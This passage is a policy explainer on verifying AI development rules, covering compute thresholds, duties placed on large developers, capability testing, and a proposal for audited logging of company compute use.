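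Baker and colleagues also warn that verifying that a developer followed a compute rule doesn't show that the rule was the right one. Even if inspectors proved that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, the model might still be dangerous.

### Duties that do not depend on finding a run

Some rules apply to the company, so regulators don't have to find the training run. A government can identify large developers by their revenue or spending on compute, then require them to assess risks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, whichever models they train. A company would still have these duties if it divided a run between sites or used a method that needs a tenth of the compute. SB 1047 partly took this approach, because its later versions covered a model only if it cost more than $100 million to train as well as passing a compute threshold. Anthropic's proposed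 threshold of 10^25 FLOP also combines the two approaches, because it would apply only to large developers.

A rule based on size would miss a small company that trains a dangerous model cheaply. Tests of ability are meant to catch such a model, because they measure what it can do regardless of how much compute it took. A law could, for example, require developers to test whether a model makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce any serious risk before releasing it widely. But a developer who is hiding won't submit a model for testing. Government testers can examine an open-weight model once it is public, as Britain's AI Security Institute does, but by then nobody can recall it.

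The third option is to make companies account for all their compute. Dean and Larsen propose that a company log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which hardware, for how long and with what data. It would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how much compute went to making its models more capable, to serving customers and to other work. In their illustration, a lab that agreed to slow down would cut the share used to make its models more capable from 66% to 20%. An outside auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe about 30 projects chosen at random from those it says do not improve capabilities.

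The log covers experiments as well as the final training run, so a company couldn't lower its total by moving work from one to the other.

Dean and Larsen think the basic version would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to cheat. A company might mislabel capability research or use outside compute without logging it. They argue that stronger audits could still keep the error to about 6%, though nobody has tested that figure on a real company. For a lab with 1.2 million H100-equivalents, as Anthropic had at the end of 2025, 6% is 72,000, more than twice what a 90-day run of 10^26 FLOP needs. An audit that accurate could show whether a lab had slowed down overall, but it could miss an entire frontier training run.
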